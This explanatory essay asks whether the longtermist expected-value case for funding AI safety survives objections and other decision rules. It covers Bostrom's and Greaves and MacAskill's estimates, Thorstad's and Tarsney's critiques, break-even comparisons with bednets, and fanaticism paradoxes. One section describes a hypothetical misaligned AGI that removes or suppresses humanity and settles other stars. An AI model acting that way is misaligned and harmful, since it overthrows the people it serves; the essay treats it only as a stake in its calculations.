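# Does the astronomical case for preventing an AI catastrophe survive a change of decision rule?

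## What the expected-value argument for preventing an AI catastrophe says

The expected-value argument for preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is a moral argument about how people who want to do good should use their money and time. According to it, even a very small cut in the chance of such a catastrophe can be worth more than a large, certain benefit to people alive today, because so many people could live in the future. The argument applies longtermism to AI. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, roughly a century or more from now, matter most in the most important choices made today.

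The catastrophe would come from misaligned AGI, meaning AI that has general abilities at or above the human level and pursues goals its makers did not intend. Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. A misaligned AGI could cause either.

### Probability, value and utility

There is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency, so probability in this argument has to mean degree of belief. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), treats the probability of a risk as roughly how confident an ideally reasonable observer would be in it, given present evidence. For example, a cave is dangerous in this sense to someone who cannot tell whether a lion lives there, even if the cave is empty.

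An outcome's value is a number that measures how good it is. The simplest versions of the argument count lives, so saving two people is twice as good as saving one. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3.

The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value is 1 life for Charity A and 10 lives for Charity B, so someone who ranks options by expected value gives to Charity B, even though the gift will probably save nobody.

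A decision rule ranks options by the probabilities and values of their outcomes, and expected value is one of several such rules. Many economists and philosophers prefer to speak of expected utility, where utility is a number for how much an outcome weighs in a choice. If utility equals the number of lives saved, the two rules agree, but utility can also rise more slowly. Suppose it is the square root of the number of lives. Charity A then scores 1 and Charity B scores 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, which reverses their ranking even though more lives are still always better than fewer. Maximising expected utility is therefore a weaker requirement than maximising expected value, and the simplest form of the longtermist argument uses the stronger requirement.

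### The argument in steps

1. The future could hold a vast number of lives.
2. Those lives count as much as present ones.
3. A misaligned AGI could forfeit those lives, or make them bad.
4. Work done now can slightly lower the chance of this.
5. One option is better than another if its expected value is higher.

If all five hold, and the number of lives is large enough to make up for the small change in probability, spending money on the work in step 4 is better than spending it on the most effective help for people alive today.

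The first step of the argument does not depend on space travel. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give humanity only a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, and assume ten billion lives per century. Multiplying ten million centuries by ten billion lives per century and by 0.001 gives 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) expected lives.

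The second step combines two claims. The first is that when a life occurs doesn't affect how much it matters. Greaves and colleagues ask the reader to choose between sparing one person from torture in ten years and sparing two people in a hundred years, and sparing two seems clearly better. The second claim is that a life that hasn't begun, and may never begin, counts as much as one already under way. Bostrom states this as a simplifying assumption. It is much more contested than the first claim, and the torture example doesn't support it, because the victims in that example exist whichever option one picks.

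Steps 3 and 4 are about cause and effect. Most consequences of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee, so a longtermist has to find some that last. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind pushes around a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is permanent in this way. Control of civilisation by an AI system may be too, because copying its software lets the system outlive any machine it runs on.

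In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) suggest that an AI catastrophe might be prevented by technical research on making AI systems do what people intend and by policy work on cooperation between companies and countries. They concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much a given sum achieves, so they rely on expert judgement and on what they regard as a cautious guess that $1 billion, well spent, lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. They add that it would be too pessimistic to think such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is a reasonable claim about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish the size.

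### From Bostrom to Greaves and MacAskill

The argument began with an estimate of what is lost by delaying space settlement. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that about 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains some 10¹³ stars. The region could then hold 10²³ people at once, so each second's delay in settling it loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they bring about, should still put safety ahead of faster technology, and he gave them the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Nothing people do now could shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades, whereas a catastrophe would forfeit the billions of years that galaxies last. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than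 10 million years (10 million is 1% of a billion).

The 2013 paper rests on a far more modest future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Multiply the two and the answer is 10⁸, which is how Bostrom arrives at his best-known claim, that so minute a reduction in existential risk is worth at least a hundred million lives. He then repeats the exercise with minds that run on computers, for which he has a figure of 10⁵² lives, and allows that figure only a 1% chance of being right. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point now comes to 10³⁰ expected lives. (Bostrom claims only 10²⁰ for it, but his own inputs give the larger number.)

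Bostrom treats 10¹⁶, the number of people who could live, as the expected loss from a catastrophe. But if humanity escapes one catastrophe, it may still fall to a later one, and the more likely that is, the fewer lives preventing the first can be expected to save. The 0.1% in the calculation by Greaves and colleagues is one way of allowing for this, and it still leaves a very large number.

In the same year, Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013), argued for the broader conclusion that what matters most is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. Avoiding an existential catastrophe is the extreme case of changing that path, and a lasting improvement in people's values would be a milder one. For Beckstead's argument, an action is significant enough if it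 makes the future one millionth better in expectation. The dissertation assumes risk neutrality, which means caring about the expected amount of value and not about how it is spread over better and worse outcomes. Beckstead treats this assumption as needing defence, and he spends two chapters on a paradox about tiny probabilities that he says he cannot solve.

Greaves and MacAskill then tried to show that the conclusion holds on a wider range of moral views, and they tested it against spending the same money on distributing bednets against malaria. They call their thesis strong longtermism. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad republished the paper in their collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The core claim is that lowering these risks by even a tiny amount could plausibly have very high expected value. It is now familiar enough that Greaves gives it only a sentence and a string of citations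 in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

### Why an AI catastrophe is different from extinction

In the scenario that Greaves and MacAskill describe, a misaligned AGI removes or permanently suppresses human beings and then continues to operate. This differs from extinction, in which the population falls to zero and stays there, though a takeover might end that way too. More resources help with almost any goal, so the AGI has a reason to settle other stars. A large workforce would also help, and nearly all the workers might be AIs. If those AIs are conscious, their lives matter morally. Bostrom's 2013 paper has a category for such futures, "flawed realisation", in which civilisation reaches technological maturity in a form that is irreparably bad.

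This difference affects who can accept the argument. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. The loss from extinction is then only the harm to people already alive. Bostrom estimated this in 2003 at about 40 years of life for each of six billion people, an enormous disaster but comparable with world poverty and disease. When the catastrophe is an AI-controlled future, a large population exists whether or not the catastrophe happens, and what matters is how well its members live. Someone who expects future lives to be bad on the whole, and so would not regret extinction, also has a reason to want those lives to be less bad.

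Greaves and MacAskill rely heavily on this point, which widens the argument's appeal but requires new premises. First, the machines must be conscious. If they feel nothing, a takeover leaves the future empty, just as extinction would, and the dispute about unborn people returns. Second, their lives must go worse than the lives that would otherwise have filled the same future. If the machines flourish, part of the supposed loss disappears. Third, the two futures would contain different individuals, so the argument must assume that such futures can be compared. The strictest person-affecting views deny this, and Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible for that reason.

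A future full of suffering can also be worse than an empty one. Its value is then below zero, so counting only the lives lost understates the gap between success and failure.

### Fanaticism

Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point strikes many readers as a sign that something has gone wrong. The name for what troubles them is fanaticism, the thesis that any sure good is worse than some arbitrarily unlikely chance of a large enough good. *Tiny probabilities of great value* has the formal version. Take any probability p above zero and any finite amount of utility u. Fanaticism holds that there is a larger amount U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. (Beckstead used the word for a related thesis about infinitely good outcomes.)

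Anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks there is no limit to how good an outcome can be has to accept fanaticism, because a probability p of any value U greater than u/p has a higher expected value than a certain u. The essay's Charity Z has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. Its expected value is 10 lives, the same as Charity B's, so it also ranks above saving one person for certain.

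The argument about AI strictly requires less than fanaticism, though it seems to require fanaticism because it has the same structure: a given project has a small chance of making the difference, and the size of the future makes up for it. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is 10²¹ times larger than Charity Z's, so one could give the larger chance full weight and still disregard Charity Z's. Greaves and MacAskill think their estimate is high enough to avoid the charge of fanaticism, at least for a whole society's spending. They still consider fanaticism one of the points where their argument is most likely to fail.

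### What a critic can change

A critic can dispute the value assigned to the outcomes by appealing to a person-affecting view or to pure time preference, which discounts a benefit merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their case.

Other critics keep the values but change the probabilities. In a model on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the value of reducing existential risk in this century is at most v/r, where v is the value of a single century and r is the risk in each century. If r is 20%, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than five centuries of civilisation. High risk makes reducing it less valuable in this model, because a humanity that survives this century will probably not survive many more. But the model still uses ordinary expected value, and a longtermist can respond with a lower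 estimate of later risks.

Changing the decision rule may change the verdict even if every value and probability stays the same. Risk-weighted expected utility, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, transforms probabilities so that worse outcomes can count for more than their probability. A donor can also be cautious about their own effect, giving extra weight to the possibility that they achieve nothing or do harm. Bounded utility sets an upper and a lower limit on the utility scale, however many lives are at stake. Small-probability discounting means ignoring states, outcomes or extreme tails whose probability falls below a threshold. Stochastic dominance ranks one option above another if, for every level of value, the first is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. How many choices this settles depends on how uncertain one is about everything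 the choice does not affect. People who think a single number for the chance of an AI catastrophe is falsely precise can use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability function with a set of them. They can combine these with the rule of maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set.

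## Writing out the calculation and finding the numbers it depends on

Greaves and MacAskill get their figure of 1 in 100,000 by multiplying two estimates. They estimate at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century that is as bad as human extinction or worse. They then suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

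The 0.1% is well below what surveys suggested when they wrote. The median answer was 5% both in a poll of 352 AI researchers and among people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The 1% is their own judgement and isn't based on a survey.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" calculates the lives saved by multiplying the cut in the probability of catastrophe by the expected number of future lives. Its main estimate of that number is 10²⁴, its low estimate 10¹⁸ and its "restricted" estimate 10¹⁴. If $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, each $100 lowers it by 10⁻¹². Each $100 then saves a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

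### The benchmark comparison and the break-even stake

A donor can spend $1 billion on bednets and save 250,000 lives, or spend it on AI safety and cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would mean the loss of 10¹⁴ lives, the AI option saves a billion lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the bednets.

How few lives could be at stake before the advantage disappeared? The two options tie when the number of lives at stake, multiplied by 1/100,000, equals 250,000:

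break-even stake = 250,000 ÷ (1/100,000) = 25 billion lives

At ten billion lives per century, the rate Greaves and MacAskill use for an Earthbound future, humanity would reach this number in only 250 years. So anyone who accepts the cut of 1 in 100,000 and counts future lives equally needs to believe only that humanity would last about that long if it escaped the catastrophe. The astronomical figures provide a margin of safety in case the cut is much smaller.

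### How many lives the future could hold

Greaves and MacAskill start with how long humanity might last. Our species has already survived 200,000 years, which implies an expected future of at least 87,000 years if only natural causes of extinction are considered. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Greaves and MacAskill then take six scenarios from work by Toby Newberry, each with a duration and a carrying capacity, which is the number of lives a place could support per century. The last column below adds the probability each scenario would need for the benchmark comparison to tie, if every other future is counted as containing no lives.

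| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives | Chance needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 4,000 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 40 million |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 1 in 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ | 1 in 4 × 10³⁴ |

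The totals differ so much that the largest scenario given any real credence accounts for nearly all of the expected number of lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives. Whether the remaining 99.99% goes to the 10¹⁴ future or to extinction makes no visible difference to the sum. Pessimistic possibilities therefore change the expected number much less than optimistic ones. If the starting assumption is ten billion people per century for a million years, a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about 100.

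The low estimate of 10¹⁸ comes from assuming a one-in-a-billion chance of the Solar System scenario and no chance of anything larger. Greaves and MacAskill concede that a case resting on the main estimate alone would depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they also do the calculation with the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. This estimate is the most useful of the three for testing the argument, because it requires neither space travel nor conscious machines.

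### How much the cut in probability matters

With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, $1 billion spent on preventing an AI catastrophe would save as many lives per dollar as bednets if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 400 million, which is 4,000 times less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose. They name one set of inputs on which their argument fails: 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and only 0.001% of that chance averted by $1 billion. The cut is then 1 in 10 billion, and $100 saves 0.001 lives, a twenty-fifth of what bednets achieve. They call this combination unreasonable, though they acknowledge that the point is contentious. A 0.001% risk is hard to reconcile with the surveys. But even if the risk is 0.1%, bednets would save as many lives per dollar if $1 billion averted only 1 part in 400,000 of it. That may be too pessimistic, but no measurement rules it out.

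Greaves and MacAskill estimate a much larger effect for AI safety spending than for their other examples. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million by 2012 and found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. They estimate that each $100 lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Their estimate for AI safety is 2,000 times larger. On the restricted estimate, in which 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, $100 spent on the survey saved 0.05 lives, twice the figure for bednets. The same amount would save 0.00003 lives if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids and 0.02 if spent on pandemic preparedness. Of the options still open to a donor, only AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bednets on this estimate, and its effect is the hardest to measure.

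The pandemic figure draws on Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion on health systems would avert at least 1% of the risk of extinction from a pandemic. Greaves and MacAskill consider this estimate very cautious, because the cost is at the top of the range and the money would pay for much besides preventing extinction. Even so, they assume that averting 1% of the AI risk would cost 250 times less.

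Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, gets a much smaller number by counting hours of work. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year put in 10¹³ hours a year, or 10¹⁶ over the next thousand years. A donor with $1 million can hire ten people for a year, which buys 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. Tarsney estimates that this changes the probability of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which assumes that all human labour over the millennium could raise that probability by only one percentage point. He means this estimate to be unfavourable to longtermism. He also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, or 10⁻⁷ per $1 million. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is equivalent to 10⁻⁸ per $1 million, which is half a million times Tarsney's and a tenth of Todd's.

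The next table shows what these differences do to the break-even stake, assuming that each extra dollar achieves as much as the last.

| Inputs | Cut in probability per $1 billion | Break-even stake (lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark comparison | 1 in 100,000 | 25 billion |
| AI risk of 5% in place of 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 | 500 million |
| $3,500 to save a life in place of $4,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 29 billion |
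| $250 billion to avert 1% of the risk | 1 in 25 million | 6 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's pessimistic inputs | 1 in 10 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tarsney's count of working hours | 1 in 50 billion | 1.25 × 10¹⁶ |

The last two stakes are larger than the restricted estimate, which assumes a million years on Earth, so someone who accepts those inputs needs a longer or more populous future. At ten billion lives per century, humanity would have to last about 25 million years to reach the first of these stakes and 125 million to reach the second.

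### Newer figures

The benchmark comparison keeps its 2021 inputs so that every decision rule is applied to the same example. Newer figures would change the comparison as follows.

The cost of saving a life is the best-measured input, but the result hardly depends on it. In January 2025 the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost at about $3,500 for its most cost-effective programme, which supplies vitamin A to children. At that price $1 billion saves about 286,000 lives. Tarsney uses about $3,000, which would put the break-even stake at 33 billion. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, uses $5,000, which would put it at 20 billion.

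Estimates of the risk matter more. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction before 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) gave 1%. These figures cover every cause of extinction and leave out takeovers that people survive. If AI accounted for a tenth of the superforecasters' 1%, the risk would be 0.1%, the benchmark figure. If AI accounted for half of the specialists' 6%, the risk would be 3% and the break-even stake would fall to about 830 million lives. That is fewer than the number of people alive today, so the calculation could in principle leave out future generations.

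More money for AI safety, by contrast, raises the break-even stake. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on the field and was spending under $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion was more than thirty years of its grants. Funders have since put more into the field, and they tend to take the best opportunities first. If the next $1 billion is a tenth as effective as Greaves and MacAskill supposed, the break-even stake rises to 250 billion lives, or 25 centuries at ten billion lives per century. They say they aren't sure their conclusion would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the best longtermist projects.

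### A gift of $10,000

A gift of $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so if effects are proportional, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. (Greaves and MacAskill write "$10 billion" at this point, but their result follows only from $1 billion.) The same gift spent on bednets saves 2.5 lives. Both effects are smaller by the same factor, so the break-even stake is still 25 billion lives.

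Greaves and MacAskill defend the assumption that effects are proportional to the size of the donation. They argue that the organisations concerned take donations of any size and that returns usually diminish, so a small gift should have at least its proportional share of the effect. But the donor to AI safety will almost certainly make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, whereas the donor to bednets will probably save somebody.

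### Later dangers and smaller populations

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, keeps expected value as the decision rule and gives future lives full weight, but disputes the number of lives used in the calculation.

One of his objections is that Bostrom left later catastrophes out of his figure of 10¹⁶ lives. If every later century carries the same risk r, humanity can expect to complete (1 − r)/r more of them. At a risk of 20%, that is four centuries, so the expected number of lives in an Earthbound future falls from 10¹⁴ to 40 billion. At 1% it falls to about a trillion, and at 0.1% to about ten trillion.

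With 40 billion lives at stake in the benchmark comparison, AI safety saves 400,000 lives in expectation, while bednets save 250,000. The objection therefore removes nearly all of the supposed benefit, but AI safety still saves more lives, by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4,000. The two options tie when r reaches two in seven, or about 29% a century.

Thorstad shows that accounting for the risk of catastrophe from all causes can reverse the verdict. Under one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ways of estimating biological risk, their $250 billion programme costs between $18 and $50 per year of life gained. Adding a 20% risk of catastrophe per century raises this to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, while the best global health work costs about $100. The AI estimate still favours AI safety after the same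 adjustments because its assumed price is so low. If it cost $250 billion to remove 1% of a 0.1% risk, AI safety would be more cost-effective only if the risk in later centuries stayed below about 0.16%.

Thorstad makes a related complaint about Bostrom's claim about one millionth of one percentage point. To have even that much chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century below about 2 in a million, which nobody alive today can arrange. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this problem because their 1 in 100,000 is a cut in the coming century's risk alone. However, they multiply that cut by an estimate of what is at stake, which has to allow for later dangers. Their restricted estimate does so only partly, because it is based on how long other mammal species have lasted, which reflects natural extinction but not the weapons and technologies that people may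 invent.

As in the model on the Practical Ethics blog, a higher risk in later centuries makes a given cut in probability less valuable. But someone who expects a 20% risk per century is unlikely to think that AI contributes only 0.1 percentage points of it. Suppose AI contributes 10 percentage points, and $1 billion still averts a hundredth of that risk. The cut is then 1 in 1,000, and the AI option saves 40 million lives, 160 times as many as the bednets. When AI is a fixed share of a constant risk, raising the risk makes the money more likely to avert a catastrophe but shortens the expected future by nearly the same factor, so the two effects almost cancel.

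Thorstad's other main objection is that Newberry's table shows how many people could live in a place, not how many will. The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from over 5 in 1965 to about 2.3, and it is well below 2 in most rich countries. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if births settle at 1.66 per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe.

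The break-even stake falls in the middle of that range. With 20 billion lives at stake, the AI option saves 200,000, which is fewer than bednets would save, and with 30 billion it saves 300,000, which is more. Smaller disasters also matter more if the population is shrinking. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, dispute the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that killing everyone is vastly worse than killing 99% of people. A war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would.

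The projection could easily be wrong over such a long period. Groups with large families might become a larger share of the population, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad doubts both, because birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, and washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to lower one's best guess, but they don't justify near-certainty about the next thousand years. Someone who is 99% confident in the projection and assigns the remaining 1% to a future of 10¹⁴ lives still expects more than a trillion lives.

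The objection is also weaker for one kind of AI catastrophe. Thorstad models every existential catastrophe as extinction, but if a misaligned AGI settled other stars, human birth rates would not limit the number of digital minds. He notes that digital populations designed to value expansion are more likely than people to approach a region's carrying capacity. If those minds can suffer, a shrinking human population does little to reduce the stakes.

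### The time of perils

The usual reply to the point about later dangers is that the present danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, a name associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before acquiring the wisdom or technology to prevent this. If humanity gets through the next few centuries, perhaps by settling other planets, the risk falls to a very low level and stays there, so a high risk now is compatible with a very long future.

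Thorstad thinks that anyone who believes the present risk is high must rely on this hypothesis to argue that reducing risk has astronomical value, and he doubts the hypothesis. Every later generation would have to keep the risk low, making sacrifices that mostly benefit its successors. If this century alone carries a one in ten risk, it would take about 100,000 centuries with no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million per century.

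On the benchmark inputs, though, the hypothesis need not be probable. A 1 in 4,000 chance that the danger passes and humanity goes on to 10¹⁴ lives is enough for a tie, even if every other future is worth nothing. The online essay *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* starts from an estimate of 10⁵² future people, and dividing that figure by a few thousand or a few million does not change the verdict for someone who gives it any weight. Thorstad's corrections could change the verdict mainly when the reduction in the probability of catastrophe is much smaller than 1 in 100,000.

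### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

In a 2020 draft of his paper, Tarsney asks whether people can predict the distant effects of what they do. Some long-range predictions are easy, such as that light from a laser pointed at the sky will still be travelling a billion years from now. But a longtermist needs to predict that one choice will leave the far future better than another would, and the effect of most choices on anything important may fade faster than the future grows.

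He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year of life in full health. The other is work that raises the chance of humanity surviving the next thousand years by the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ derived above. He represents fading as a probability r, in each later year, of an event that wipes out the difference the work has made, such as extinction from another cause.

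Suppose humanity stays on Earth and keeps producing about 6 billion QALYs a year, as it does now. The expected benefit of the work is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r, which exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 1 in 80 million per year. Hardly anyone would be confident that the risk is that low. More generous inputs make the threshold far easier to meet. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper assumes a cut of 1 in 10 billion and a civilisation with a hundred times the value of today's, and finds that r can be as high as 0.006 a year, or about 45% a century. Greaves and MacAskill's cut, which is 1 in 100 million for $1 million, gives the same threshold for a civilisation with only today's value.

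Tarsney's other model keeps the tiny cut but lets humanity start settling the stars after a thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of settled stars then grows with the cube of time. The longtermist option wins if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% a century. According to the Global Priorities Institute, Tarsney considers this towards the higher end of plausible values, so the model favours longtermism, but not conclusively. Thorstad replies that settlers would stop to fill each new planet before moving on. If filling a planet takes a thousand years and the next is five light years away, the threshold drops to about 0.145% a century, and at Tarsney's original threshold the health programme is 500 times better.

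### Why uncertainty raises the average

Nobody knows which of these inputs is right, and that uncertainty usually makes the expected value larger. Suppose someone's best guess is 10¹⁴ future lives, but they think the true figure is equally likely to be ten times smaller or ten times larger. The average of 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ is about 5 × 10¹⁴, five times the best guess. If the error could be a factor of 100 either way, the average is about 50 times the best guess. The average rises because multiplying the best guess by 100 adds 99 times its value, while dividing it by 100 subtracts less than its value.

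The same is true of risk. At ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is 40 billion if the risk in each later century is 20%, and about ten trillion if it is 0.1%. Someone who thinks the two risks equally likely should expect about five trillion lives. Averaging the risks first and using 10% would give only 90 billion. The results differ because the longer humanity lasts, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along, so nearly all the expected lives in the distant future come from the low-risk case.

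Greaves and MacAskill run into this in their pandemic calculation, where the estimates of risk differ by several powers of ten. They use a geometric mean, the square root of the product of two estimates, because an ordinary average would in effect adopt the highest estimate. This is a sensible way to be cautious, but expected value calls for the ordinary average. Evidence that lowers someone's best guess therefore does little to lower the expected value unless it also makes the optimistic possibilities much less likely. (This assumes that the work is not just as likely to do harm.)

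Averaging restores the case for the longtermist option in Tarsney's models, but much of that case then comes from very small probabilities. The Global Priorities Institute gives an example with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the space-settlement model is right, a 1 in 1,000 chance within that model that r is no higher than one in a million per year, and a one in a million chance that the average settled star supports at least 10²⁵ lives at a time. If these are independent, the probability that all three conditions hold is 10⁻¹². Multiplying this by the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the $1 million makes the difference gives 2 × 10⁻²⁶, about the same as the chance that Charity Z saves anyone.

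## Deciding whether tiny probabilities may settle a choice

Suppose a donor can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, so a donor who ranks options by expected value takes it and almost certainly saves no one. Most people think this is the wrong choice. Many also think that it would still be wrong however many lives the gamble might save, which means they reject fanaticism.

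The gamble's odds are not very far from those an ordinary donor to AI safety faces. On the benchmark inputs, a $10,000 gift has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, only a hundred times the gamble's chance of success. The full $1 billion has a chance ten million times the gamble's.

### Whether to trust the intuition

In Bostrom's 2009 thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. Pascal doubts this, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Dylan Balfour's "Pascal's mugger strikes again" (2021) replaces the magic powers this mugger claims with existential risk. The new mugger appeals to research on how many people could live in the future, and to the minute chance that an everyday act affects whether they do. If Bostrom's figure of 10⁵²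 lives has a 1% chance of being right, even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance that handing over the wallet makes the difference is worth ten billion lives in expectation.

Pascal could fairly answer the mugger that keeping the wallet is just as likely to save humanity as handing it over, since there is no evidence either way. The same answer is a poor objection to a safety project that is more likely to help than to harm.

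Other philosophers question the intuition itself. Wilkinson points out in *In defence of fanaticism* that people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Barrett (2024) accepts in *In Defence of Moderation* that such biases exist but argues that resistance to fanaticism gets stronger on reflection. The experiments also concern probabilities that people ought to take seriously and don't, so they are weak evidence that people are wrong to disregard a chance of one in a trillion.

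Bradley Monton defends ignoring very small probabilities without relying on intuition. He argues that maximising expected value is a good policy in the long run because gains and losses average out, but a person lives only once, and a one-in-a-trillion chance will almost certainly not come up in a lifetime. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that over enough choices even such gambles pay off. But this averaging requires gambles that succeed or fail independently, and gifts to prevent an AI catastrophe do not, because they all bear on the same event.

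### The devil's trades

Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of one per cent.

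| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1 in 2 |
| 11,508 | 10¹¹⁵⁰⁸ | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 27,618 | 10²⁷⁶¹⁸ | about 1 in a trillion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks worth making and multiplies the expected number of years of life by 9.99. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

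Beckstead and Thomas prove that every rule for ranking gambles must have one of three unwelcome features:

- Recklessness, which is almost the same thing as fanaticism: however small a chance is, a large enough finite prize makes it better than a given sure good.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
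- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a rule isn't timid, for every ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower probability of a large enough prize. A finite number of such steps takes the probability from 1 down to any level above zero. If the rule is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the rule is reckless.

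Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit. A rule is timid if it caps utility or ignores the most extreme outcomes when they are improbable enough. A few philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, would give up transitivity instead. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do so, but they think it fair to take the idea more seriously given the drawbacks of the other options.

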